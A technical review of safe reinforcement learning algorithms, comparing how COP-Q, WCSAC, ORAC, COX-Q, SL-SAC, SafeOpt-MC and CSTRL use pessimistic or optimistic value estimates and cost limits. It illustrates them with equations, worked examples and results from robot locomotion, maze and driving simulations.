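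In navigation, the smaller $\beta$ matters more than the correlation. If the multiplier is 1 and the reported correlations use negated cost, the reward margin with $\beta = 0.5$ would be 0.35 standard deviations at zero correlation and 0.25 at CarButton2's correlation of −0.25. Soft actor-critic methods usually take the smaller of two reward estimates, a margin of 1. If SACLag-UCB and CAL did so here, the correlation explains 0.10 of the 0.75 difference between their margin and the 0.25 on CarButton2.

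### When the safety signal counts only survival

The most natural safety signal for a walking robot is 1 for every step it stays upright, with speed and effort counted as reward. In their main hard-safety experiment, Li, Zanger and colleagues also included forward speed in the safety signal. They tested the simpler signal separately on the same four robots, with the independent version as the only comparison.

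With the survival signal, COP-Q was no safer than the independent version. On the hopper and the humanoid, its results also varied widely between training runs. Li, Zanger and colleagues attribute this to an ill-conditioned covariance matrix and present the test as deliberately difficult.

The result matters because the humanoid, where COP-Q had its largest advantage, is one of the two robots on which training became unstable. Both experiments used the same robot with the same danger of falling, but they counted different parts of the signal as safety. An engineer who followed the published method but defined safety as survival could lose the whole benefit. Adding speed to the signal allows the critics' estimates to differ at every step, but then the safety value no longer measures safety alone, and COP-Q gives speed some of the priority meant for safety.

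The safety return curves combine survival with speed, so a higher curve does not necessarily mean fewer falls, and the falls table is better evidence for that. The correlation of −0.41 for the humanoid also relates errors in reward to errors in a mixture of survival and speed, which makes it weaker evidence for a simple trade-off between walking fast and staying upright.

### Experiments that could isolate the cause

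COP-Q differs from the separate-bound methods in at least three ways: it uses the covariance, it has a smaller margin at the same $\beta$, and it needs at least three joint critics, while the conservative version has two. Any of these differences could change how quickly a robot learns. Li, Zanger and colleagues did not report a run with the covariance set to zero or a series of runs with different values of $\beta$.

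The missing run would be easy to set up, because COP-Q with equal weights and zero covariance becomes a method with separate bounds at $\beta = 0.71$. If a humanoid trained this way, with the same number of joint critics, also fell only about 30 times, the smaller margin or the additional critics would explain the result. If it fell 900 times, the covariance would be the likely cause.

Both explanations are credible because margins accumulate in the learning target. Suppose the critics' reward estimates have a spread of 0.1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$. Separate bounds would eventually lower the reward estimate by 9.9. The smaller margin alone would lower it by 7.0, or by 3.5 with the humanoid's measured correlation included. Too large a margin on cost held back CAL's reward, so a smaller margin may well have helped COP-Q regardless of the covariance.

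Varying $\beta$ would also show how much the results depend on tuning, including whether 0.7 or 1.5 would have worked as well for the walking robots. Reversing the order so that reward comes first in the Cholesky factor would test the claim that the order protects safety. The covariance and the critics would stay the same, so any increase in falls would come from the order.

The same research group had already run such experiments for COX-Q. Li, Kooij and Spaan trained one version without its exploration rule and another with ORAC's rule instead. All versions earned more reward than the competing methods, so the researchers could attribute most of that gain to the critics. In the speed-limit tasks, they could attribute the control of training cost to the exploration rule. They also compared the critics' cost estimates in navigation with the costs the robots later incurred. A similar check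 for COP-Q would show whether its safety estimates are conservative, which cannot be determined from returns or falls.

Li, Zanger and colleagues have released their code, so other groups could run these tests, but there appears to be no published replication or follow-up. At the start of September 2026, Delft University of Technology's page for COP-Q still listed it as a preprint, with no journal or conference.

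## Optimistic and averaged estimates compared

COP-Q is less pessimistic about reward than methods with separate bounds, which may be why it learned faster. An agent can be even less pessimistic by acting on the plain average of its critics, or on an upper bound that makes uncertain actions look better. The best estimate depends largely on whether the agent can gather more data after a bad choice.

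### What each rule can lose

Suppose the estimate $\hat Q(a)$ of every action is within $b(a)$ of its true value $Q(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one the agent chooses. If it chooses the action with the highest lower bound, then

$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - 2b(a^*).$$

The outer steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because no action has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. If the agent chooses by the mean estimate, the same reasoning gives

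$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - b(a^*) - b(\hat a),$$

and if it chooses by the upper bound,

$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) + b(\hat a) - 2b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*) + b(a^*) - 2b(\hat a) \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - 2b(\hat a).$$

| The agent chooses by | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | $2b(a^*)$ |
| Mean | $b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$ |
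| Upper bound | $2b(\hat a)$ |

With a fixed dataset, the agent cannot make any $b(a)$ smaller. The lower-bound rule then needs good data on only the best action, and data recorded while a competent controller walked the robot will usually include good data on that action. The upper-bound rule needs good data on whichever action it chooses, and it tends to choose actions with little data.

If the agent can try again, the upper-bound rule corrects its own mistakes. Either the uncertain action turns out to be good, or the new data shrink its $b$ until another action looks better. Suppose $b(a) = c/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials, and the agent has tried each of $k$ actions once. Choosing one action $n$ more times loses at most

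$$2c\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right) \le 4c\sqrt{n},$$

and the total over $T$ rounds is at most $4c\sqrt{kT}$, an average of $4c\sqrt{k/T}$ per round. With four actions and $c = 1$, the average loss is at most 0.8 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000. The lower-bound rule has no such guarantee. An agent that never tries the best action learns nothing more about it, so it may lose up to $2b(a^*)$ in every round.

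This argument for optimism assumes that a bad choice does harm only in the round when the agent makes it. That assumption fails for a robot that breaks a leg, because it has no later rounds in which to use what it learned.

The loss in the table is measured relative to the best action, so it differs from the value the robot obtains. Suppose the estimated reward is $39 \pm 2$ for a familiar walk and $42 \pm 20$ for an untried leap. The lower-bound rule chooses the walk, and the other two choose the leap. Choosing the walk loses at most 25, which happens if the walk is worth 37 and the leap 62. Choosing the leap loses at most 19, which happens if the walk is worth 41 and the leap 22. The pessimistic choice can therefore lose more relative to the best action, but it guarantees a value of at least 37 instead of 22. If the value is survival, that guarantee usually matters more than the missed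 opportunity.

### Pessimism with fixed data

Even with fixed data, pessimism is not always the better rule. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied an agent that must pick one of $k$ actions from a fixed record of past outcomes. They compared rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average outcome of action $i$ and $n_i$ the number of times it appears in the record. A negative $\alpha$ gives a lower bound, zero the plain mean, and a positive $\alpha$ an upper bound.

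They proved that all three rules have nearly the same worst-case expected loss. For suitable $\alpha$, this loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/\min_i n_i}$, where $\delta$ is a small error probability, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends on the action with the least data, because that action might be the best one or only look like it.

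The rules perform very differently on particular problems. The lower bound does well if the record covers at least one good action thoroughly, while the upper bound does well if the record covers all the actions worse than some good one, so that none of them still looks attractive. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both cases in simulations with 100 actions. The lower bound did better when the recorded behaviour had mostly repeated the best or tenth-best action, and the upper bound did better when the record contained few trials of the best actions and many of the rest.

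To see which case is more common, they supposed that $m$ of the $k$ actions, picked at random, have plenty of data and the others have one trial each. The lower bound then has the better guarantee with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

The subtracted term is the chance of picking exactly the $m$ worst actions. The result is 50% for one well-tried action out of two, and 99.6% for five out of ten. In simulations of the actual losses, the lower bound also did better on a growing share of problems as the number of actions rose.

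A replay buffer is not a random selection, though. Early in training, it may contain little except falls and clumsy steps, which is close to the one case where the optimistic rule does better. Later, it contains mostly competent behaviour, which favours pessimism. This suggests that an agent should become more pessimistic as it learns, although Xiao and colleagues' proofs cover single choices, not sequences.

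They also proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible result on every problem. For any rule that does well on one problem, there is another where it loses arbitrarily many times more than a rule suited to that problem. They defend pessimism on the narrower ground that its loss is at most about a logarithmic factor larger than the unavoidable error in predicting the best action's value, which matches the $2b(a^*)$ in the table. Neither the mean nor the upper bound has this property.

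### A maze where caution fails

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), introduced in 2021, is cautious about chance in the environment. It replaces the expected cost in the Lagrangian problem with the conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst outcomes:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r^{\pi} - \lambda\left(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z_c^{\pi}) - d\right)\right].$$

A quantile critic estimates the distribution of cost.

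McCarthy and colleagues tested it in GuardedMaze, a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route passes a cell that may contain a guard, and costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one. The long route always costs 4 and earns less reward because it takes more steps. The cost limit is 5. The short route costs 4.7 on average when the chance of a guard is 15%, and 3.8 when it is 10%, so it meets a limit on expected cost in both cases. But the worst 5% of trips all cost 20, so an agent that limits the cost of those trips should take the long route.

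| Chance of a guard | SACLag | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The table gives the share of ten training runs that ended with the agent taking the long route. SACLag, which limits only the expected cost, always learned the short route, as it should. In the runs where WCSAC failed, the agent never reached the goal by either route.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failures to overestimates of the long route's cost. The agent avoids the route, as CAL avoids the fast gait, and so never collects the data that would correct the estimate. However, they infer this from the agent's behaviour and do not report the critic's estimates for the long route.

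In early experiments, agents got stuck in the maze's upper right corner without exploring the long route properly, so the researchers added a bonus of 1 there to encourage exploration. Even with the bonus, WCSAC failed in 11 of its 20 runs. With only ten runs per setting, differences as large as those between WCSAC and ORAC would arise by chance about 9% of the time in the first setting and 7% in the second (Fisher's exact test). Pooling the two settings brings this below 1%, so ORAC's advantage is probably real.

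### How ORAC explores

ORAC keeps WCSAC's cautious policy and adds a separate one for gathering data. Suppose the learned policy proposes actions around a mean $\mu_T$ with covariance $\Sigma_T$. Before each action in training, the algorithm computes the direction in which an optimistic score rises fastest,

$$g = \nabla_a\left[Q_r^{\text{high}}(s,a) - \bar\lambda\, Q_{c,\alpha}^{\text{low}}(s,a)\right]_{a=\mu_T},$$

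and shifts the mean that way:

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma_T\, g}}.$$

The robot then acts at random around $\mu_E$. The number $\delta$ limits how far exploration can move from the learned policy, and it falls to zero during training.

Both bounds favour uncertain actions. $Q_r^{\text{high}}$ is the mean reward estimate plus a multiple of the critics' disagreement. For cost, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from each quantile, then averages the quantiles for the worst outcomes. When the critics' estimates for a route differ widely, the bounds give it a higher reward and a lower cost than the average estimates do, so the robot is more likely to try it. The cost bound stays high for a route to which the critics all assign similarly high costs.

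The weight on cost changes at every step:

$$\bar\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \left(d - Q_{c,\alpha}^{\text{low}}\right)\right).$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and a limit of 5, an optimistic cost estimate of 4 lowers the weight to 1, and an estimate of 6 raises it to 3. The robot therefore explores for reward where the estimated cost is below the limit and gives more priority to cost elsewhere.

The critics and the learned policy train on the resulting data as in WCSAC, so the deployed policy is still cautious. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for safe policies at deployment but doesn't guarantee safe exploration during training. This makes sense in a simulator, but on a physical robot the lower bound on cost would steer exploration towards the actions whose danger is most uncertain. Some algorithms combine optimism with proven safety, but only under stronger assumptions.

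Outside the maze, the gains were smaller. The researchers trained both algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium on ten seeds, with a limit of 10 on the mean cost of the worst half of episodes. On PointGoal1, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 against WCSAC's 33.8, and both met the limit. On PointButton1, ORAC's worst-half cost was 9.6, just under the limit, against WCSAC's 11.9, but its reward was slightly lower, at 13.9 against 14.2. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes instead, both algorithms exceeded it on PointButton1, with costs of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC.

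The amount of optimism also mattered. On PointButton1, raising the multiplier on reward uncertainty from 4 to 5 increased the worst-half cost from 9.6 to 13.5. Lowering the multiplier on cost uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 also increased it, to 14.3. Less optimism about cost thus led to a less safe final policy, perhaps because the robot collected less data where its cost estimates were poor. The altered versions ran on only four seeds, so this is weak evidence at most.

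#### How much of the problem is risk aversion?

Other experiments show low returns for WCSAC. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) compares it with the paper's own algorithm, SL-SAC, using a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, WCSAC had a return of 5.48 and a cost of 3.17, while SL-SAC had a return of 11.04 and a cost of 16.93. On CarGoal1, WCSAC had a return of 10.34 and a cost of 6.80, while SL-SAC had a return of 22.16 and a cost of 10.07. On both tasks, WCSAC left most of the permitted cost unused and earned about half of SL-SAC's return.

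SL-SAC also limits the worst outcomes, so risk aversion alone can't explain the gap. The two algorithms differ in how they train their reward critics and how they set the multiplier. WCSAC sets its multiplier using its critic's estimate of the worst costs, so an overestimate raises the multiplier. SL-SAC avoids this by using the worst costs measured in recent episodes. WCSAC did well on some other tasks, including a four-legged robot under a speed limit, where its return was 2,846, compared with 1,707 for SACLag. Caution seems to do the most harm in navigation, where the robot has to travel through unfamiliar places to earn any reward.

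### Exploration within a cost limit

ORAC's main weakness is that its exploration can exceed the cost limit throughout training. Li, Kooij and Spaan's COX-Q algorithm changes both the direction and the length of the exploratory shift to prevent this.

#### Resolving conflicting gradients

ORAC adds the reward gradient to the weighted cost gradient. If the reward gradient is much larger, the sum can point towards higher cost even when the robot is over the limit.

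Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the upper bound on reward and $g_c$ that of the lower bound on cost. When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, COX-Q looks for the direction closest to the usual sum, $g_r - \lambda g_c$, that satisfies

$$\langle g_r, g\rangle \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle g_c, g\rangle \le 0.$$

To first order, a small step in such a direction lowers neither the reward estimate nor the safety estimate. The products weight each part of the action by how much the policy already varies it.

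Suppose a robot can lengthen its stride or bend its knees more, and the policy varies both equally. A longer stride raises reward by 3 and cost by 1 for each unit of change. Bending the knees raises reward by 1 and leaves cost alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the usual sum is

$$(3, 1) - (1, 0) = (2, 1),$$

which lengthens the stride and raises the cost. COX-Q removes the part that raises cost and keeps $(0, 1)$. The robot bends its knees, which still improves the reward.

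In the paper's derivation, exploration below the limit follows only the reward gradient. The pseudocode keeps the weighted cost term there, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which version the released code uses.

#### Limiting the step

COX-Q then decides how far to move. Let $s$ be the rate at which the critics' mean cost estimate rises along the chosen direction, and $\eta$ the longest step the algorithm allows. The step is

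$$\eta^* = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if the cost estimate falls along the direction,} \\ \min\left(\eta,\; \dfrac{d - Q_c^{\text{mean}}}{s}\right) & \text{if it rises and is still within the limit,} \\ 0 & \text{if it rises and is already above the limit.} \end{cases}$$

If the cost limit is 5 and the estimated cost starts at 4.4 and rises by 0.3 per unit of step length, a full step of 3 would bring the estimate to 5.3. COX-Q instead takes a step of 2, which brings it to 5. On a slower timescale, it also adjusts the longest permitted step, shortening it when the average cost of recent experience exceeds the limit and lengthening it when the average is below the limit.

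The step rule uses the mean cost estimate, with no margin for disagreement between the critics. It also assumes that cost rises linearly along the step. How well COX-Q controls cost during exploration therefore depends on how accurately the critics predict it.

#### Pooling the quantiles

For this reason the algorithm also changes how the critics learn. It uses truncated quantile critics, an existing method in which several critics each predict a set of quantiles, which the algorithm then pools and sorts. To counter selection bias, it drops a few of the highest values for reward and a few of the lowest for cost, then trains every critic on the values that remain.

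If the pooled cost quantiles are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean is 2, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 3. An engineer can finely adjust this pessimism by changing how many values to drop. Pooling also averages out some of the noise in individual critics, which makes the learning targets more stable.

However, critics trained on the same pool may agree too closely. Li, Kooij and Spaan name this as the method's main limitation, because COX-Q uses the critics' disagreement to decide where to explore. In unfamiliar states, a shared target could hide the uncertainty that should guide the robot's exploration.

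### Three traffic scenarios

Li, Kooij and Spaan compared the exploration rules most directly in simulated driving. A car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left at an intersection or a T-junction without traffic lights. A collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation incurred a cost of 10. The cost limit was 0.01, which in effect allowed no unsafe events. As a result, the car stayed above the limit throughout training, where COX-Q's rule for conflicting gradients applies.

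The paper compares COX-Q with a rebuilt version of ORAC that uses the same pooled quantile critics. The comparison therefore tests exploration, but it does not test the original ORAC. Each table cell gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs, the number of those runs in which the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds, and the number of unsafe events in training.

| Scenario | SACLag | CAL | ORAC, rebuilt | COX-Q |
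|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 / 2 / 1,570 | 186 / 1 / 1,544 | 97 / 887 / 3,215 | 99 / 0 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 33 / 0 / 1,755 | 23 / 1 / 739 | 18 / 12 / 3,589 | 12 / 0 / 1,123 |
| T-junction | 55 / 0 / 1,965 | 36 / 17 / 1,675 | 28 / 86 / 3,837 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

In overtaking, ORAC and COX-Q collided almost equally often, but ORAC's optimistic exploration produced a policy so hesitant that the car ran out of time in 44% of the runs. Excluding those runs, ORAC had 97 collisions in 1,113 runs (8.7%), compared with 5.0% for COX-Q. Optimistic exploration also led to more unsafe events during training, about twice as many as COX-Q in overtaking and more than three times as many at the intersection.

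During training, however, CAL had somewhat fewer unsafe events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, and SACLag had fewer in overtaking. COX-Q had far fewer collisions than CAL after training, with 99 against 186 in overtaking. The exploration rule may not be the reason, because CAL also lacked the quantile critics.

Each algorithm was trained only once per scenario because training took so long. The 2,000 test runs measure one trained policy accurately, but not how results would vary with another training run. A difference such as 12 collisions against 18 could disappear with a new seed. Even ORAC's 887 timeouts might come from a single unlucky run, although it also had the most timeouts in the other two scenarios. Some collisions in the overtaking scenario may also have been unavoidable, because the simulator lets other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

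### Where exploration is not the bottleneck

In the navigation tasks, Li, Kooij and Spaan found that COX-Q did about as well with ORAC's exploration rule, or with no optimistic exploration, as with its own rule. Hazards are sparse in these tasks, so actions that increase reward seldom also increase cost. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of steps early in training, and in fewer than 2% on the task where a robot pushes an object to a goal.

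The cost estimates were a larger problem. Early in training, they were well below the costs the robots later incurred, and the robots exceeded the cost limit in both training and testing. The researchers conclude that in tasks with rare costs, underestimating costs restricts performance more than exploration does.

If the critics predict a cost near zero everywhere, the robot always appears to be within the limit, so COX-Q follows the reward gradient and rarely shortens its steps. Li, Kooij and Spaan suggest replaying rare and informative experience more often so that the critics learn more from each collision.

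A margin based on disagreement among the critics cannot correct an error they all share, but it still seems better than no margin, since CAL exceeded the limit much more often without one.

### Averaging the critics

The plain average neither rewards nor penalises uncertainty. It also reduces selection bias, since independent errors partly cancel. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, a single critic overestimates the chosen action by 1.54 on average. Averaging $N$ independent critics reduces this bias to $1.54/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1.09 for two critics and 0.69 for five. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates left a bias of 0.67, about the same as averaging five.

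Real critics share much of their error. If half the variance of each critic's error is common to all of them, averaging five critics reduces the bias only to 1.19, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 1.09. Averaging also doesn't protect against actions with little data, where the average's errors are largest.

SL-SAC mixes the two approaches. It trains $M$ pairs of reward critics, takes the smaller estimate from each pair and averages the results:

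$$y = r + \gamma\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\min\left(Q_{2m-1}, Q_{2m}\right) - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right).$$

If three pairs of critics estimate an action's value as $(10, 14)$, $(9, 11)$ and $(12, 12)$, the target averages the lower estimate from each pair, giving $(10 + 9 + 12)/3 \approx 10.3$. This is between the overall minimum of 9 and the mean of 11.3. Adding pairs makes the target steadier without making it more pessimistic. For independent normal errors, it stays 0.56 standard deviations below the mean on average, while the minimum of six critics is 1.27 below.

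Keswani and colleagues found that SL-SAC remained effective with a single pair, which leaves nothing to average. Its good results therefore don't depend on averaging. They may come more from the random noise that the algorithm adds to each critic's training to keep the critics different.

### Do regularised critics still need pessimism?

A margin corrects an estimate after the critic has made it, whereas regularisation changes how the network learns so that it makes smaller errors. One common form is layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale. Another is periodically resetting the networks to fresh weights, which restores their ability to learn.

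Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested whether such techniques make pessimism unnecessary. They built 64 versions of soft actor-critic by combining four options for pessimism (including none), four for network regularisation and four for preserving the ability to learn. They ran each version with ten seeds on 14 simulated tasks, seven involving locomotion or similar control and seven involving manipulation with a robot arm.

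Pessimism helped little, and it often lowered performance once the critics had another form of regularisation. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose, such as taking the smaller of two estimates. On one hopping task, taking the smaller estimate hurt performance whatever else the researchers added. Overestimation was still associated with poor performance, but there were better ways to reduce it than a fixed margin.

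Tactical Optimism and Pessimism was an exception among the pessimistic methods and did well on the control tasks. It switches between a few levels of $\beta$ during training and favours those that have recently brought higher reward, which may have helped because the right amount of caution perhaps changes as the agent learns. Generalized Pessimism Learning also adjusts $\beta$, but it uses the critics' estimated error, and its results were the least reliable of all. Adjusting the margin therefore requires a good signal. Recent reward would be a dangerous signal for a safety margin, because an agent can often earn more by taking greater risks.

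Later evidence is mixed:

- *FastTD3* (2025), a method for training humanoid robots quickly in many parallel simulations, left out layer normalisation. Without it, the smaller of two estimates generally worked better than the average.
- *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of one algorithm with and without the minimum. Removing it raised the score from 287 to 332 on a task of swinging up a two-link arm, lowered it from 965 to 870 on spinning an object with a finger, and changed little on most other tasks.
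- *FastDSAC* (2026) found layer normalisation important for a humanoid with 61 joint commands, but of little use for locomotion in simpler settings.
- According to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), normalisation left the variation in soft actor-critic's performance unchanged or made it larger.

The effect of normalisation evidently depends on the task, as it did in earlier experiments by Nauman and colleagues, where it was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did poorly in manipulation. An engineer who drops the minimum because the network has layer normalisation should also test the version that keeps it.

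All of this evidence comes from learning reward, and it applies only partly to cost. Regularisation can reduce errors from fitting noisy targets, but it cannot supply collisions missing from a replay buffer. Underestimating cost also tends to do more damage than overestimating reward. It seems reasonable to average the reward estimates of well-regularised critics and keep a margin on cost.

COX-Q already does something similar. Its actor maximises the mean reward estimate and uses an upper bound on cost, while optimism affects only the choice of actions during training. A simple alternative to COP-Q could likewise use the mean reward estimate, with the same joint critics and a lower bound on safety. It would need no covariance, and comparing it with COP-Q would be another way to test how much the correlation matters.

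## When conservative bounds guarantee safety

An agent can explore optimistically and still be provably safe, but only if its bounds contain the true values with a known probability. A critic ensemble does not provide such bounds, because its critics can all give the same wrong value.

The bounds must also hold for every safety constraint, every option and every round of learning at once. If each option's bound has a 95% chance of being right, about 50 of 1,000 options would have wrong bounds. An agent that looks for the highest reward among the options that seem safe may well pick one of those 50.

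### Trying only what the bounds certify

Safe Bayesian optimisation meets these requirements for the simpler problem of tuning a controller's settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) applied it to a quadrotor drone. Each trial runs the drone with one setting $a$ and gives noisy measurements of its performance and of several safety functions $g_i(a)$, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A setting is safe if every $g_i(a)$ is at least zero.

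A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings give similar results, turns the measurements into a mean and a standard deviation for each function at each setting. The lower bound $l_i(a)$ is the mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations. In the simplest version of the rule, which appears in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a setting counts as safe if its lower bound is above the safety threshold. SafeOpt-MC, the algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues, also uses a limit $L$ on how fast the safety functions can change between settings:

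$$S_n = \bigcap_i \bigcup_{a \in S_{n-1}} \left\{a' : l_i(a) - L\,\lVert a - a'\rVert \ge 0\right\}.$$

Because of the intersection, a setting must pass the test for every safety function. Suppose $L = 2$ and a known safe setting has lower bounds of 0.6 for obstacle distance and 0.2 for motor load. The first bound shows that all settings within a distance of 0.3 are safe for obstacle distance, but the second shows that only those within 0.1 are safe for motor load, so the drone may change the setting by at most 0.1. The test does not include performance, so a high expected gain cannot make an unsafe setting eligible for a trial.

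Within the safe set, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings that, once measured, might allow it to prove that others are safe. It tries whichever of these it is most uncertain about. It needs at least one setting known to be safe at the start and can reach others only through safe steps, so it will not discover a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

The guarantee depends on the size of $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true values throughout the process if

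$$\beta_n = B + 4s\sqrt{\Gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $s$ is the noise level, $\Gamma_n$ is the most that the measurements so far could reveal about the functions, and $B$ is an upper limit on the functions' norm, which measures how irregular they are. With $B = 2$, $s = 0.1$, $\Gamma_n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 3.5. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.005 raises $\beta$ only to 3.6. But if the true norm is 6, $\beta$ should have been 7.5, so the guarantee no longer applies.

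The weak point is therefore the norm. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that a tight bound on it is notoriously difficult to obtain in practice. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) removes the confidence intervals from the safety test and uses them only to decide where to explore. Such methods rely on a bound on how fast the functions change, which is easier to interpret than a norm but, as Tokmak and colleagues point out, usually also unknown.

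### Dividing the permitted error

SafeOpt-MC treats all the functions as one larger function, so a single probability covers them together. Other algorithms build a separate bound for each constraint and divide the permitted error among them. If each of $n$ bounds fails with a probability of at most $\delta/n$, the chance that at least one fails is at most

$$n \cdot \frac{\delta}{n} = \delta.$$

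With five constraints and $\delta = 0.1$, dividing $\delta$ equally among the constraints allows each bound to fail 2% of the time. Without the division, each could fail 10% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 50%.

Dividing $\delta$ equally among $n$ constraints widens the margins only modestly. For an average of bounded measurements, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)}$, so at $\delta = 0.1$, ten constraints need margins 41% wider than one constraint does. The division works however the errors are related, so it requires no estimate of their correlation, but it is more cautious than necessary when the bounds tend to fail together.

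### Zero violation with several rewards and limits

The problem is harder when a robot acts over many steps, because its actions also determine which states it reaches. CSTRL, the main algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, handles several rewards and several cost limits in this setting. It assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. A limit can apply to a single step or to the total over an episode.

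The agent also starts with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe, meaning its expected cost is below every limit. Each round of learning then goes as follows.

1. From its past visits, the agent estimates the rewards, the costs and the chance of each next state, and computes a margin for every estimate. The margins shrink with the square root of the number of visits.
2. It adds the margins to the rewards and adjusts its candidate policy to earn more of this optimistic reward.
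3. It moves the candidate to the nearest policy that could meet every limit if the costs were as low as the margins allow.
4. It computes the candidate's worst plausible cost $U_j$ for each limit $d_j$, using the highest plausible costs and the least favourable plausible transitions.
5. It runs the known safe policy with probability $\psi$ and the candidate otherwise, and keeps to that choice for the whole episode.

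The candidate can thus be ambitious, because the last two steps protect the limits. If the safe policy has known costs $q_j$, the probability of running it is

$$\psi = \max_j \frac{\max(0,\; U_j - d_j)}{U_j - q_j},$$

where a limit that the candidate certainly meets contributes zero. Suppose a robot has limits of 5 on collisions and 6 on motor wear. The safe policy costs 1 and 2, and the candidate's worst plausible costs are 9 and 7. The ratios are $4/8 = 0.5$ and $1/5 = 0.2$, so the robot runs the safe policy half the time. Its expected collision cost is then at most $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5$, exactly the limit. As the data accumulate, $U_j$ falls and the robot needs the safe policy less often.

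The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent executes and the policy it finally returns have zero constraint violation. However, this guarantee applies to expected cost, averaged over the random choice in step 5. In an episode where the robot runs the candidate, the expected collision cost could be 9, and the actual cost could be higher by chance. The guarantee is therefore better suited to limiting wear or energy use than to preventing a fall that breaks the robot.

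#### Balancing the rewards

The limits take care of safety, but the agent still has to balance its rewards. CSTRL measures how far each reward's value $V_i$ falls short of $V_i^*$, the best value that reward could reach within the limits. Apart from a small constant, it minimises

$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(V_i^* - V_i)}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the importance of reward $i$. For a small $\mu$, this is close to the largest weighted shortfall. The formula is a smooth version of a measure named after the mathematician Tchebycheff.

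Suppose speed and energy efficiency have equal weights of 0.5. One policy has shortfalls of 0 and 8, and another has 4.5 on both. A weighted sum ranks the first policy higher because its total shortfall is smaller. At $\mu = 1$, the smooth Tchebycheff measure is 4.02 for the first and 2.94 for the second, so CSTRL selects the balanced policy. By varying the weights, a user can obtain every safe trade-off in which no reward can improve without another getting worse.

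To learn the values $V_i^*$, the agent runs one extra episode per reward in each round, with the same safety check. A variant of CSTRL first explores without weights and later computes a safe policy for any weights the user chooses, without collecting more data.

#### How quickly the gap closes

The gap between the returned policy and the best safe one shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes $T$, so four times as many episodes halve the bound. For limits on total cost, the largest term in the bound is usually

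$$\max_j \frac{H^2}{(d_j - q_j)^2}\; H^3\,|S|^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{T}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Take the robot above, with 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term falls below 1 only after about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ episodes. Actual learning may be much faster than such a worst-case bound, but the paper contains no experiments that would show it.

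The first factor is smaller when the safe policy's costs are further below the limits. If those costs were 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, the term would be 16 times larger, and the agent would need 256 times as many episodes to compensate.

### When the safe policy is not fully known

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can run that policy until its average costs are clearly below the limits. It then uses upper bounds on those costs in place of the true values and continues as before. In the example, with a million episodes planned and $\delta = 0.05$, the initial phase takes at most about 950 episodes. The robot still has zero violation throughout, because it runs only the safe policy in that phase.

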